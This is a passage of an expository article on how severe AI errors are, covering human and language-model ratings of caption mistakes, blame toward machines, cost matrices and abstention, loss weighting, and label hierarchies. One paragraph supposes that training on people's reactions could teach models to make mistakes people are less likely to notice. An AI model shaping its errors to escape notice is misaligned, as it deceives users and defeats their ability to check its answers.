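The researchers had instead expected the type of clothing to matter more than its colour, because a shirt's main purpose is to cover and warm the body. They had also expected mistakes about people to matter more than mistakes about clothes. Afterwards they suggested that colour mistakes seem bad because people see them at a glance, and gender mistakes because gender matters socially. If so, gender mistakes may have scored low because they are closer to insults. Heracleous (2022), in *Gradations of error severity in Automatic Image Descriptions in English*, repeated the study with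 English speakers and also found that the type of mistake affected the ratings.

*Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a new version in Chinese, in which 25 university students rated 64 items. Half the items paired a faulty description with a photograph, and the other half paired one with the correct description. The researchers also gave the items to four language models. The table gives average scores relative to age mistakes, so a negative number means the raters scored a mistake as worse than getting the age wrong.

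| Raters | Wrong gender | Wrong colour | Wrong type of clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in 2020, photograph and correct text | −9.6 | −14.1 | −4.7 |
| People in 2025, photograph | −27.6 | −20.1 | +0.6 |
| People in 2025, correct text | −25.3 | −12.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-4o, photograph | −9.2 | +2.1 | +12.9 |
| Doubao, photograph | −13.8 | −10.4 | −4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3, correct text | −15.6 | +1.0 | +8.3 |

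Both groups considered colour and gender mistakes worse than age mistakes. The 2020 group rated colour mistakes worst, although the gap between colour and gender was small enough to be due to chance, while the 2025 group clearly rated gender mistakes worst. The two groups also ranked age and clothing-type mistakes in opposite orders, but the difference was not significant in either study when people could see the photograph.

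Sun and colleagues suggest that their students paid closer attention because they were in a laboratory, and that seeing the correct description may have influenced the earlier volunteers. The choice of examples may matter just as much. With only seven or eight photographs, one glaring example, such as the purple shirt, or one odd phrase can shift an average by several points. In the 2020 study, descriptions that called an adult a child scored 9 points lower than those that called a child an adult. The researchers suspect this was because all the descriptions used a polite counting word that sounds odd with children.

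All four language models gave gender mistakes their lowest scores, as the students did. But GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models rated colour mistakes as no worse than age mistakes. Only Doubao, a model from ByteDance, ranked the mistakes much as people did, and most of the differences between its scores were not significant. Sun and colleagues think the models have learned social norms about gender but lack the special way human brains process colour. The experiment doesn't test that explanation. The students rated colour mistakes as worse than age mistakes even without a photograph, so if vision is the reason, they must have been imagining the colours.

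Overall agreement can be good despite such gaps. The two DeepSeek models received only text, yet their scores had correlations of 0.67 and 0.69 with those of students looking at the photographs (1 would be perfect agreement). Doubao and GPT-4o, which also received the photographs, had correlations of 0.68 and 0.60. A developer who used DeepSeek-V3 in place of human raters would get roughly the right scores overall but would underrate almost every colour mistake. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

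### Whether AI mistakes are stranger than human ones

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that AI mistakes are set apart by their "weirdness" rather than their frequency or severity. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, several at a time, and often know that they are out of their depth. They say a language model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to claim that cabbages eat goats, and would sound equally confident either way. They concede that people share some of these oddities. For instance, rewording a question can change the result of an opinion poll as well as a model's answer.

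*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) allows a partial test of these claims. The benchmark contains 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants, and 18 models answered each question six times. To be included, a question had to have "shock value", meaning that a leading model's failure would look absurd given what people think it can do, and at least one of several earlier models had to have got it wrong. Because of this selection, the benchmark can't show what share of AI mistakes in everyday use are strange, but it does show what models' failures on easy questions look like.

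AI models seem to make different kinds of mistakes from people. Across 19 kinds of question, models tended to do worse where people did better, with a correlation of −0.64 between their accuracies. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. The figures for people and models come from overlapping but different sets of questions, and selecting questions that earlier models had failed may have strengthened the contrast.

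The claim that AI mistakes don't cluster looks wrong. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, and models from different companies often failed the same question. In one group of four variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. Models failed that variant in 78 of 108 attempts and failed the other three a total of 11 times.

But users would struggle to predict the clusters. When one of the 12 best models failed on a group of four variants, it usually failed on only one and answered the other three correctly every time. Someone who sees a model miscount the mugs in a photograph therefore learns little about whether it will miscount them in a similar one. The mistakes would still seem random to users, as Schneier and Sanders say.

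Many of the wrong answers were not very strange in themselves. In 40% of the classified failures (32% according to a second automated judge), the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. People can also be off by one when they count keys bunched on a ring. In 42 stranger cases, mostly from small models, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. People made odd mistakes too. When asked about an event that never happened, three out of four named a real treaty.

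Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their failures, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. They did not check how often the models hedged when right, so it isn't clear whether hedging is a sign of a mistake.

The best models were also more accurate than the people. The top five got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, while individual people got 91% of the questions they attempted. The models did better even though the researchers had dropped questions that two or more of the four human testers missed, which favoured the people. These failures are shocking because people expect a system that can do advanced mathematics to be able to count mugs, not because models fail more often than people do. The same mistake would surprise nobody if a cheap toy made it, so how strange a mistake seems depends on the system's reputation.

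Evidence from pictures not chosen for their shock value is mixed. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 image classifiers with people who sorted the same small photographs into ten categories. The classifiers tended to make the same mistakes as each other and different ones from people, even when they were trained on different people's labels. But both classifiers and people did worse on the pictures that people took longest to label or disagreed about. The pictures that were hard for the classifiers were only slightly harder than the others for people. Classifiers seem to have trouble with the pictures that people find difficult, and with some others as well.

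### When a machine makes the same mistake

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people condemn a mistake more when a machine makes it. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* reports an experiment in which 198 people each read six stories about crashes caused by a driver's mistake. Some read about human drivers and others about automated ones, and the traffic situation was either simple or complex. Participants blamed automated drivers more than human drivers in both situations. They also blamed both kinds of driver more when the situation was simple, so people also judge other people more harshly for failing at an easy task.

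Other studies of crashes found the opposite. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one in which a human and an automated driver sharing a car both made a mistake, and participants blamed the automated driver less. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites two studies that reached opposite conclusions about crashes of equal severity.

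*How Humans Judge Machines*, a book about how people in the United States reacted to descriptions of human and machine actions, suggests that some of the differences arise because "people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes". According to Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, condemnation of a machine rose with the harm it did, while condemnation of a person depended on harm multiplied by perceived intention. People therefore condemn a person less than a machine for an accident, because nobody intended the harm.

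The same principle predicts that people will be more lenient towards machines when they would suspect a human of bad motives, and researchers found this for discrimination. An article for the World Economic Forum (2021) reports that in cases such as hiring and university admissions, participants considered the human's bias slightly more harmful and less moral than the machine's. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* describes a study in which discrimination by an algorithm caused less outrage than discrimination by a person, perhaps because people assume algorithms have no prejudices.

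People still object when a machine treats a group badly. *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt* reports that participants regarded seven real incidents as moral violations, including one in which a passport-photo system registered Asian applicants' open eyes as closed. None of these experiments concerned photo labels, but people would presumably have been even more outraged if a Google employee, rather than software, had labeled Alciné's photographs "gorillas".

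Blame also depends on who else was involved. In a 50-person experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI system got an average blame score of 78 and its human user 45. But *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that people held a person more responsible for a bad outcome when that person's teammate was an AI rather than another human. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people blame an AI more if they think it has a humanlike mind. In interviews for *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), some people blamed the programmer or the user, and one found an AI's behaviour "funnier than bad".

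Blame is a poor measure of a mistake's severity because people can blame the machine, its user or its maker for the same mistake and the same damage.

### Using reactions as a standard

Strange mistakes can mislead people about how reliable a system is. Parents in the field experiment lost trust in Dewey after two odd answers, although most of its answers are very useful. If evaluators judged systems by such reactions, a system with 30 plausible mistakes in a thousand answers might score higher than one with 10 absurd ones.

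Dreyfuss and Raux don't call these reactions irrational. Most users know little about how an AI works, and what they know about people is a natural starting point. Users who ignored how hard a task is for people and learned about the system one task at a time would avoid some false conclusions, but this might take much longer. Users can also learn from a strange mistake that they can't rely on their sense of what is easy to decide which answers to check. Schneier and Sanders make a similar point about business advice, where the user needs to be sure both that a model understands what makes a product profitable and that "it won't forget what money is".

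The objection is strong against using people's reactions to estimate how often a system is wrong, because evaluators can count its mistakes directly. It is much weaker against using them to judge how insulting a mistake is. A label is degrading because of what it means to people, so evaluators have to ask people to find out how insulting it is.

People's reactions can also understate harm, because people don't react to mistakes they haven't noticed. The participants who accepted most of the wrong labels on impossible sentences weren't harmed, but a patient who accepts a dangerous combination of drugs might be. To measure this harm, evaluators need experts who can recognise the mistake, or records of what happened to the patients.

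Van Miltenburg and colleagues raise a related question about their own ratings. Counting some types of mistake more than others makes sense for predicting how people will respond to a description, but if the aim is to measure quality more objectively, the ratings may only show that people are biased against certain mistakes. Evaluators who want to predict people's responses still have to convert the ratings into weights and handle disagreements between raters.

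Some researchers would also use such reactions in training. Schneier and Sanders suggest penalising models more for mistakes that people find hard to understand. In MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux suggests taking into account how people's inferences from each answer affect their trust. Both ideas could make AI easier to work with, but they could also teach models to make mistakes that people are less likely to notice. If a chatbot recommends 400 tablets a day, the patient will probably ask a pharmacist, but if it recommends four when the safe dose is two, the patient may take them.

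## Building the cost of errors into training or decisions

A program can take the severity of its mistakes into account only if somebody supplies numbers for it. These usually form a cost matrix, a table of how bad each possible answer would be for each possible truth. The numbers may come from a taxonomy of categories, a public survey or an engineer's guess. Engineers can put them into the loss during training, apply them afterwards when the program picks an answer, or use them to change which answers are available. These methods have given different results in experiments, though they can look interchangeable in theory.

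### The expected-cost rule

Let C(j, k) be the cost of answering j when the truth is k, and let p_k be the model's probability that the truth is k. With q possible labels, the expected cost of answering j is

C(j, 1) × p₁ + C(j, 2) × p₂ + … + C(j, q) × p_q.

The expected-cost rule is to choose the answer that minimizes this sum. Later work usually cites the statement of the rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001).

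Choosing the most probable label minimizes expected cost when every right answer costs 0 and every wrong answer costs 1, because the expected cost of answering j is then 1 − p_j, the total probability of all the other labels. When some errors cost more than others, a less probable label can be the better answer, as "dog" was in the earlier street scene.

When there are only two labels, the rule reduces to a threshold. Call the labels 0 and 1, and let p be the probability that the truth is 1. Answering 1 has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(1, 0) + p × C(1, 1), and answering 0 has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C(0, 0) + p × C(0, 1). If wrong answers cost more than right ones, answering 1 is at least as good when p is no smaller than

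t = [C(1, 0) − C(0, 0)] / [C(1, 0) − C(0, 0) + C(0, 1) − C(1, 1)].

If right answers cost nothing, t is the cost of wrongly answering 1 divided by the total cost of the two mistakes. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that t is enough to compare classifiers. Replacing the four costs in the table with t for wrongly answering 1, 1 − t for wrongly answering 0 and zero for right answers only rescales and shifts every classifier's average cost, so it never changes which classifier is better. Lecture slides from LMU Munich point out that multiplying all the costs by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the best decisions unchanged, so nobody has to decide what a unit of cost is.

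Elkan warns that a cost table can be economically incoherent if people measure its entries from different starting points. A lender who refuses a loan keeps the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid it. If a table assigns a cost to refusing a good customer but not to refusing a bad one, it counts missed profit in one entry and lost money in another. The documentation for scikit-learn, a software library, uses Elkan's lending problem to demonstrate a tool that adjusts a classifier's threshold after training.

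### Equal costs and the 2015 error

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that treating all errors as equally costly led to the labelling of Alciné's photographs. Russell separates perceiving from deciding. A network that gives a 70% chance of a Norfolk terrier and a 30% chance of a Norwich terrier is only perceiving, and should be as accurate and well calibrated as possible. Posting a label on someone's account is an action with consequences, so the designer has to specify the cost of each mistake. Russell considers it "almost certain" that Google's algorithm assigned the same cost to every error, which would make calling a person a gorilla no worse than confusing the two terriers. Slides for a 2019 talk, *Provably Beneficial AI*, describe this as minimizing loss with a "uniform loss matrix".

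Russell infers this from how such systems usually work, and doesn't cite anyone at Google. The inference is plausible. Log loss, the standard training loss, doesn't depend on which wrong labels receive the remaining probability, and Google blocked the word only after Alciné complained, which suggests that the software had not treated it specially before.

Equal costs explain why nothing stopped the label from appearing, but not why the network gave "gorilla" a high probability, which the two former employees attributed to a shortage of photographs of Black people. Both explanations matter because unequal costs can prevent a mistake only if the network gives the correct label a non-negligible probability. If the network had given "person" a 5% chance, a high cost for this error would have been enough to suppress the label, but almost no finite cost would have been enough if that chance were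 one in a billion.

### A person, a gorilla or no label

A program can also abstain from labeling a case. Turney notes that a cost matrix can have an extra row for the cost of assigning a case to "unknown".

For example, a program might label a picture "person" or "gorilla", or leave it unlabelled. Using invented numbers, calling a person a gorilla costs 1,000, calling a gorilla a person costs 1, and leaving any picture unlabelled costs 0.1. One person called a gorilla is then as bad as 10,000 missing labels. The last column of the table gives the expected costs for a picture with a 5% chance of showing a person and a 95% chance of showing a gorilla.

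| Answer | Cost if it is a person | Cost if it is a gorilla | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gorilla" | 1,000 | 0 | 50 |
| "Person" | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| No label | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

"Gorilla" is the most probable label by a wide margin, but it is also the worst answer. The program should abstain.

If p is now the chance that the picture shows a person, "gorilla" is better than abstaining only when 1,000 × p is less than 0.1, so p has to be below 0.0001. "Person" is better than abstaining only when 1 − p is less than 0.1, so p has to be above 0.9. Between these values, the program should show nothing. If it had to choose one of the two labels, it could show "gorilla" whenever p was below about 0.001. Allowing it to abstain makes this condition ten times stricter, because abstaining avoids the insult at a cost of 0.1, while calling a probable gorilla a person has an expected cost of almost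 1.

Abstention doesn't help much if all wrong labels have the same cost. If that cost is 1 and the cost of abstaining is 0.1, a program that is 95% sure of "gorilla" would show the label, because the expected cost of showing it is only 0.05.

The rule also suppresses correct labels. The network in the earlier example gave a photograph a 67% chance of showing a person, 24% a gorilla and 9% a car. If calling a car a person also costs 1, the label "person" has an expected cost of 0.33, so the program would leave the picture unlabelled. Raising the cost of abstaining to 0.5 would restore the label, but the program would then accept five times as much risk when showing "gorilla".

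One way to avoid this trade-off is to let the loss assigned to abstaining depend on the situation. *CATWAY* (2026) does this for robots that receive spoken or written instructions. A language model's answers provide probabilities for four conditions, one of which is that the instruction is clear. The robot then carries out the instruction, asks a question or refuses, depending on which has the lowest expected loss. In one table that *CATWAY* tests, refusing a clear instruction has a loss of 8, while asking an unnecessary question about it has a loss of 1. The operator sets these numbers, so a hospital and a warehouse could use the same model with different tables. A photo app could similarly ask its user who or what is in a picture, though a question such as "Is this a gorilla?" would repeat the insult.

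### Checking a probability of one in 10,000

The worked example requires the program to distinguish a risk of one in 10,000 from a slightly larger one. To be 95% confident that the risk was below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 pictures that the program would label as gorillas, with no person in any of them. If the true risk were exactly one in 10,000, a sample this size would still contain no people about 5% of the time.

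Pictures of dogs and landscapes wouldn't count towards the 30,000, because the program doesn't give them the relevant score. Repeated pictures of the same animal or person, such as the 80 of Alciné's friend, would count for little. The result would also hold only for the mix of people in the collection, so a network could pass while being dangerously wrong about a small group.

Ordinary training doesn't do much to make such small probabilities accurate. Raising the probability of the right label from 0.999 to 0.9999 reduces the log loss on a picture by only 0.0009, but reduces the predicted risk of a mistake tenfold. In the worked example, that reduction can determine whether the program shows the label or shows no label.

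The program would label some people "gorilla" even if its probabilities were perfect. If it gave that label to ten million pictures, each with a risk of showing a person just below one in 10,000, almost 1,000 of them could show people. Under the cost matrix, applying the label is still the better choice, because even 1,000 such mistakes would cost one million, the same as leaving all ten million pictures unlabelled. A company that would find even ten such mistakes intolerable would need to set a cost much higher than 1,000 for each.

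### The price of blocking a label

The higher the cost assigned to calling a person a gorilla, the lower the risk of that mistake must be for the program to show the label. At a cost of one million, the risk can be at most one in ten million. Blocking the label amounts to making the cost infinite, because the permitted risk is then zero and the network's probabilities are never exactly zero.

Blocking the label means users can't find their gorilla pictures by searching for "gorilla". With the costs above, leaving a million gorilla pictures unlabelled costs 100,000, as much as calling 100 people gorillas. So the block is worthwhile if it prevents more than 100 of these insults per million gorilla pictures. Google's spokesman made the same kind of comparison in 2023. The label probably has little benefit for most users, since few of them photograph gorillas and those who do can find the pictures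 by date or place, but a wildlife researcher would benefit enough to want it back.

A finite cost would let the label return once the software became reliable enough, but an unlimited cost would keep it blocked however accurate the software became. This might be part of why the block lasted for at least eight years, although Google could also have doubted that its software had improved enough.

A photo app can assign an unlimited cost to an egregious error because showing no label is nearly harmless. A self-driving car has no equally safe option. If its makers assigned an unlimited cost to hitting a pedestrian, it would have to brake for every shadow. If they also assigned one to causing a rear-end collision, braking and driving on would both have an unlimited expected cost, and the expected-cost rule could not choose between them.

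### Costs that nobody has specified

Russell doubts that Google could have specified the costs of millions of possible confusions in advance, and would instead have the program treat them as uncertain. The program could occasionally ask its designers whether mistaking a dog for a cat is worse than mistaking a person for an animal, and it could refuse to label some pictures until it had more information. The slides describe this as starting from a probability distribution over cost matrices, which would make some pictures safe to label immediately.

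Suppose a program gives a picture a 95% chance of showing a seal and a 5% chance of showing a person, and abstaining costs 0.1. If calling a person a seal were certain to cost 1, the label "seal" would have an expected cost of 0.05, so the program should use it. But suppose there is a 1% chance that "seal" is a slur somewhere, in which case the mistake would cost 1,000. The average cost of the mistake is then about 11 and the label's expected cost is 0.55, so the program should abstain. If a designer confirmed that the word was harmless, the program could use it from then on.

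To make a single decision, a program needs only the average of the possible costs, not the true cost. Its uncertainty about the cost helps identify the questions that could change many decisions. But the starting distribution of costs has to allow for the bad case. Designers who hadn't thought of "gorilla" as a slur in 2015 might have given a cost of 1,000 almost no probability, and the program would have had no reason to ask about it.

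### Putting costs into the training loss

Engineers can also use costs earlier, while the network is still learning. The table compares the main options.

| Where the costs enter | What they can treat differently | What it takes to change them |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on the training loss | Mistakes about people and mistakes about other subjects | Retraining |
| Penalties on particular confusions | Every pairing of a truth with a wrong label | Retraining |
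| Choice of answer after training | Every pairing of a truth with a wrong label | A new cost matrix |
| Abstention | Doubtful pictures and clear ones | A new cost for silence |
| List of labels | Permitted and forbidden answers | A new list |

The simplest way to reweight the loss is to multiply the log loss on each picture by a number that depends on its true label. If the weight for label y is w_y and the true probability of label y is p_y, the best output for the network is no longer p_y but

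w_y × p_y / (w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + w_q × p_q).

With two labels and weights of 99 to 1, a true probability of 1% for the favoured label becomes an output of 50%, and a true probability of 5% becomes 84%. The program can then show the label with the highest output, because the outputs already include the cost of errors. Anyone who needs the original probabilities can divide each output by its weight and rescale the results to add up to 100%.

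Changing the number of training examples has a similar effect, and Elkan proved a theorem that gives the right proportion when there are two labels. If a program normally answers "person" when the probability of a person is above 50%, and engineers want it to do so above one in 1,001, they could keep only one gorilla picture in every thousand. They would then lose most of what the network could learn from those pictures. They could instead repeat every picture of a person a thousand times, which keeps all the data but makes training much slower.

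Weights on true labels are a crude way to prevent the 2015 error, because they can't distinguish between wrong labels. A higher weight on pictures of people makes the network less likely to call a person a gorilla, but also less likely to call a person a statue. According to *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025), several early methods turned a full cost matrix into weights by adding up the costs of all the mistakes for each true label. Suppose a system has a thousand labels, and calling a person a gorilla costs 1,000 while every other mistake costs 1. The costs add up to 1,998 for pictures of people and 999 for pictures with any other label, so a mistake that costs a thousand times as much only doubles the weight.

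Penalising the particular confusion is more precise. Engineers could add 1,000 times the probability the model gives "gorilla" to the log loss on every picture of a person. Two models in the second section had the same log loss on a picture of a person, although one gave "gorilla" 1% and the other gave it 39%. The penalty would add 10 to the first model's loss and 390 to the second's.

The drawback is that the network's outputs are no longer probabilities. With only two labels, if 95% of pictures of a certain kind show a gorilla, the network minimizes its average loss on them with a "gorilla" output of about 1.9%. The program would rarely insult anyone, but the wildlife researcher would have to undo the penalty before using its outputs. Applying the cost matrix to these outputs as well would count the costs twice.

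Autor and colleagues derive a more general loss that gives the network partial credit for each label according to how good an answer it would be. For many cost matrices, a formula can recover ordinary probabilities from the outputs. But their experiments use only the simpler weights on true labels.

### Why training on the costs can backfire

Autor and colleagues found that penalizing serious mistakes more heavily in training did not teach a network more about them in either of the two applications they studied, although it seems natural that it would.

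The first application was finding diseases in chest X-rays with deep neural networks. Failing to detect pneumonia can kill a patient, while a false alarm is mostly an inconvenience, so pneumonia received 99 times the weight of any other label. Further experiments put three other conditions in place of pneumonia. The second application was sorting small photographs from two standard collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a type of network called a vision transformer. Here the extra weight went to the most difficult category, which was cats in the first collection and maple trees in the second.

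They trained one set of networks with the weights and another without, then adjusted the second set's outputs using the formula above so that both sets reflected the same priorities. Because training involves chance, they trained each network five times, and they compared the results on pictures kept out of training. The weighted loss in the table is what the first set was trained to reduce, so lower is better. The value of the final labels counts each correct label by its weight, so higher is better. All figures are averages over the five runs.

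| Emphasised label | Weighted loss, trained with weights | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards | Value of labels, trained with weights | Value of labels, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
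| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adjusting afterwards gave a lower weighted loss every time, by 7% for pneumonia and 27% for cats. For every label except infiltration, the worst of the five adjusted networks beat the best of the five trained with weights. A further X-ray test, which gave rarer conditions proportionally higher weights, had the same outcome.

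The final labels improved less. Their value rose by about 6% for pneumonia and 2% for pneumothorax, but not at all for cardiomegaly or infiltration. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the weights made the networks' probabilities worse, but the resulting decisions were often about as good as those made without the weights.

Autor and colleagues explain the failure by noting that a loss function has to encourage the network both to learn to tell the pictures apart and to choose the right output given what it has learned. Weights in the loss function encourage the right choice, but they can reduce the benefit of learning.

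Suppose half the patients have pneumonia, and engineers weight the loss by 1.98 for those patients and 0.02 for the rest, a ratio of 99 to 1 with an average of 1. A network that gives every X-ray a 50% chance of pneumonia has an average loss of 0.693 with or without the weights. With the weights, it can reduce this to 0.056 by giving every X-ray a 99% chance, without learning anything about the pictures. If it then learns a pattern that separates the patients into two equal groups, one with a 90% chance of pneumonia and the other with a 10% chance, its loss falls by only another 0.017. Without the weights, learning the same pattern reduces the loss by 0.368. Gradient descent follows such reductions, so weighted training pushes the network much more weakly towards learning the pattern.

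Multiplying both weights by a large number would not solve the problem because, as Autor and colleagues point out, engineers would normally compensate by using smaller gradient descent steps.

It is less clear that this explains the X-ray results, because the medical conditions were rare. For example, only 0.3% of the training images showed pneumonia. A weight of 99 to 1 turns a probability of 0.3% into an output of about 23%, so there is much to gain from learning to tell patients apart. Autor and colleagues note that weights can strengthen the incentive to learn when probabilities are extreme.

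Another possible explanation is noise. When a few images have 99 times the weight of the others, the network depends heavily on the accidental details of those few. Statisticians have long known that such noise can make weighted estimates less precise than unweighted ones under certain conditions. Autor and colleagues object that, if noise were the explanation, unweighted training should do better even without the adjustment afterwards, and it didn't. This objection seems weak, since unadjusted outputs ignore the costs and would score badly on a weighted loss however much the network had learned.

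Earlier studies had found less difference between the methods. According to Autor and colleagues, Elkan conjectured in 2001 that including costs in training might add little if the decision already took them into account. In 2022, Vanderschueren and colleagues compared methods and concluded that using costs in the decision mattered more than where else they were used.

Elmachtoub and colleagues found that training directly on costs avoids large losses when a model is clearly wrong about the world, but this advantage depends on the model being too rigid to express the right probabilities. The new results need not conflict with that finding, because large networks are very flexible and may be closer to the case where it is better to estimate the probabilities first and apply the costs later.

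For a photo service, the practical advice would be to train without costs and apply the cost matrix to the calibrated outputs. The company could then respond to a complaint by changing one entry in the matrix instead of retraining the network. But a weight of 99 to 1 is small compared with the costs in the gorilla example, and the experiments don't show which method works better when a decision depends on a risk of one in 10,000.

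### Weights that fade during training

An older finding is another reason to be cautious about weights. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influenced deep networks early in training but had less effect as training continued.

The likely reason is that a large network can eventually fit almost all its training pictures. Once it gives the right label a probability of 0.9999 on every picture, the log loss on each is about 0.0001, and multiplying some of these losses by 99 barely changes where the network draws the line between categories. A smaller model that can't fit every picture has to get some wrong, and the loss weights determine which ones.

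Byrd and Lipton restored part of the effect with two common training techniques, one that keeps the network's multipliers small and one that rescales the numbers passing between its layers. But neither technique has an obvious setting for making one mistake count, say, 99 times as much as another, so an engineer would have to find it by trial and error.

Later work attributed the problem more to log loss than to network size. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, showed that weights keep their influence with losses that shrink more slowly than log loss as the network becomes more certain. In their experiments, such a loss could improve test accuracy on images by as much as 9% over weighted log loss.

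Fading probably doesn't explain the results in *Misaligned by Design*. Autor and colleagues obtained their best results within the first ten passes through the training data, and for pneumonia the networks trained with weights did worse at every stage. The weights still had an effect, because these networks did much better on the weighted goals than unweighted networks without the adjustment.

### Changing the list of labels

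The list of possible labels can affect severe mistakes as much as the costs assigned to errors do. CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, made this easy to test because users write the list themselves. The model compares a picture with a short text for each label and picks the closest match, so changing the list doesn't require retraining.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and tested how it labeled 10,000 pictures of faces. The possible labels included ordinary descriptions of people, four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). CLIP assigned non-human labels to 4.9% of the faces. The rate was about 14% for Black people and below 8% for every other group. It gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of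 the men and 9.8% of the women.

CLIP did especially badly on children, choosing a non-human or crime-related label for 35% of the faces of those aged three to nine. When the researchers added the label "child" to the list, this fell to about 4%, with no change to the network. CLIP divides a fixed total of probability among the labels it is given, and the first list had no good description of a child. The rate fell much less for adults, from 16.3% to 15.0% among people in their twenties.

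These figures come from a 2021 model tested with a list of labels chosen to provoke mistakes, so they don't indicate how often current systems make them. Many newer models also write free-form descriptions of pictures, so there is no list to edit. Where there is a list, the results suggest that it should be checked for missing labels as well as dangerous ones.

Some labels can be removed without losing any correct answers that a picture could support. For example, a photo service can stop applying "thief" to faces, because a face can't show whether someone is a thief. Blocking "gorilla" does lose correct answers, because some pictures show gorillas.

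## Distance between categories as a measure of severity

A program with a thousand labels can make 999,000 different mistakes, and nobody is likely to rate the severity of each one by hand. A tree of categories can supply the ratings automatically, on the principle that a mistake is worse the further the wrong label is from the right one in the tree. Calling a terrier a bus is therefore worse than calling it a cat.

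The usual measure of distance uses the lowest common ancestor of two labels, the narrowest category that contains both. The severity of a mistake is the height of this category, the number of steps from it down to the furthest label below it. In a small example tree, Norfolk and Norwich terriers are dogs, Siamese and Persians are cats, dogs and cats are animals, cars and buses are vehicles, and animals and vehicles are things.

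| True label | Answer | Lowest common ancestor | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norfolk terrier | Norwich terrier | Dog | 1 |
| Norfolk terrier | Siamese | Animal | 2 |
| Norfolk terrier | Bus | Thing | 3 |
| Car | Bus | Vehicle | 1 |

ImageNet's categories already form a tree, because its makers took them from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns under broader ones. The organisers of the ImageNet contest at first scored programs by both accuracy and distance in this tree. They soon dropped distance because both measures ranked the programs in the same order.

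### Fewer mistakes of the same severity

Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Making Better Mistakes*, applied the abandoned measure to well-known networks from several years of research. Later networks made far fewer mistakes, but the average severity of those mistakes had hardly changed. The researchers suspected this was partly because few modern training methods used any information about how categories are related.

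They proposed two changes to log loss. One splits the probability of a label into steps down the tree. In the small tree, the probability of "Norfolk terrier" is the probability of "animal", times the probability of "dog" given an animal, times the probability of "Norfolk terrier" given a dog. Log loss is the sum of the losses on these steps, and the new loss gives less weight to the lower ones. In a strong version, each step counts about 61% as much as the step above it. Suppose two networks both give 60% to the correct label, "Norfolk terrier", but one gives the other 40% to "Norwich terrier" and the other gives it to "bus". Both networks have the same log loss, but under this version of the new loss, the second network's loss is 2.7 times the first's.

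The other change, called soft labels, replaces the training target of 100% on the right label with a distribution that spreads some of the probability over the other labels, giving more to nearer ones. For a Norfolk terrier in the small tree, one setting gives a target of about 79% for the right breed, 15% for the other terrier, 3% for each cat and 0.5% for each vehicle.

The table gives results for a subset of ImageNet with 608 categories and a tree of height 13.

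| Training method | Mistakes per 100 pictures | Average severity of a mistake | Average severity over all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 31.6 | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| Weighted steps, mild | 32.3 | 6.87 | 2.22 |
| Weighted steps, strong | 37.2 | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| Soft labels, mild | 31.7 | 6.98 | 2.21 |
| Soft labels, strong | 37.3 | 6.62 | 2.47 |

The strong settings made the average mistake about 5% milder but caused about 18% more mistakes. On photographs of plants and animals from the website iNaturalist, the mild settings did better, lowering average severity from 2.43 to about 2.34 with no loss of accuracy.

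The last column counts a right answer as zero, and by that measure the strong settings made results worse on ImageNet. Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) explained why in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*. They counted the mistakes at each height of the tree and found that the networks trained with strong settings made about as many severe mistakes as before, plus many extra mild ones. The extra mild mistakes lowered the average severity per mistake.

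Soft labels also worsened calibration. On the ImageNet subset, confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 1.6 percentage points with log loss and 59 points with strong soft labels. A standard correction reduced the 59-point gap to 11.

### Using the tree at decision time

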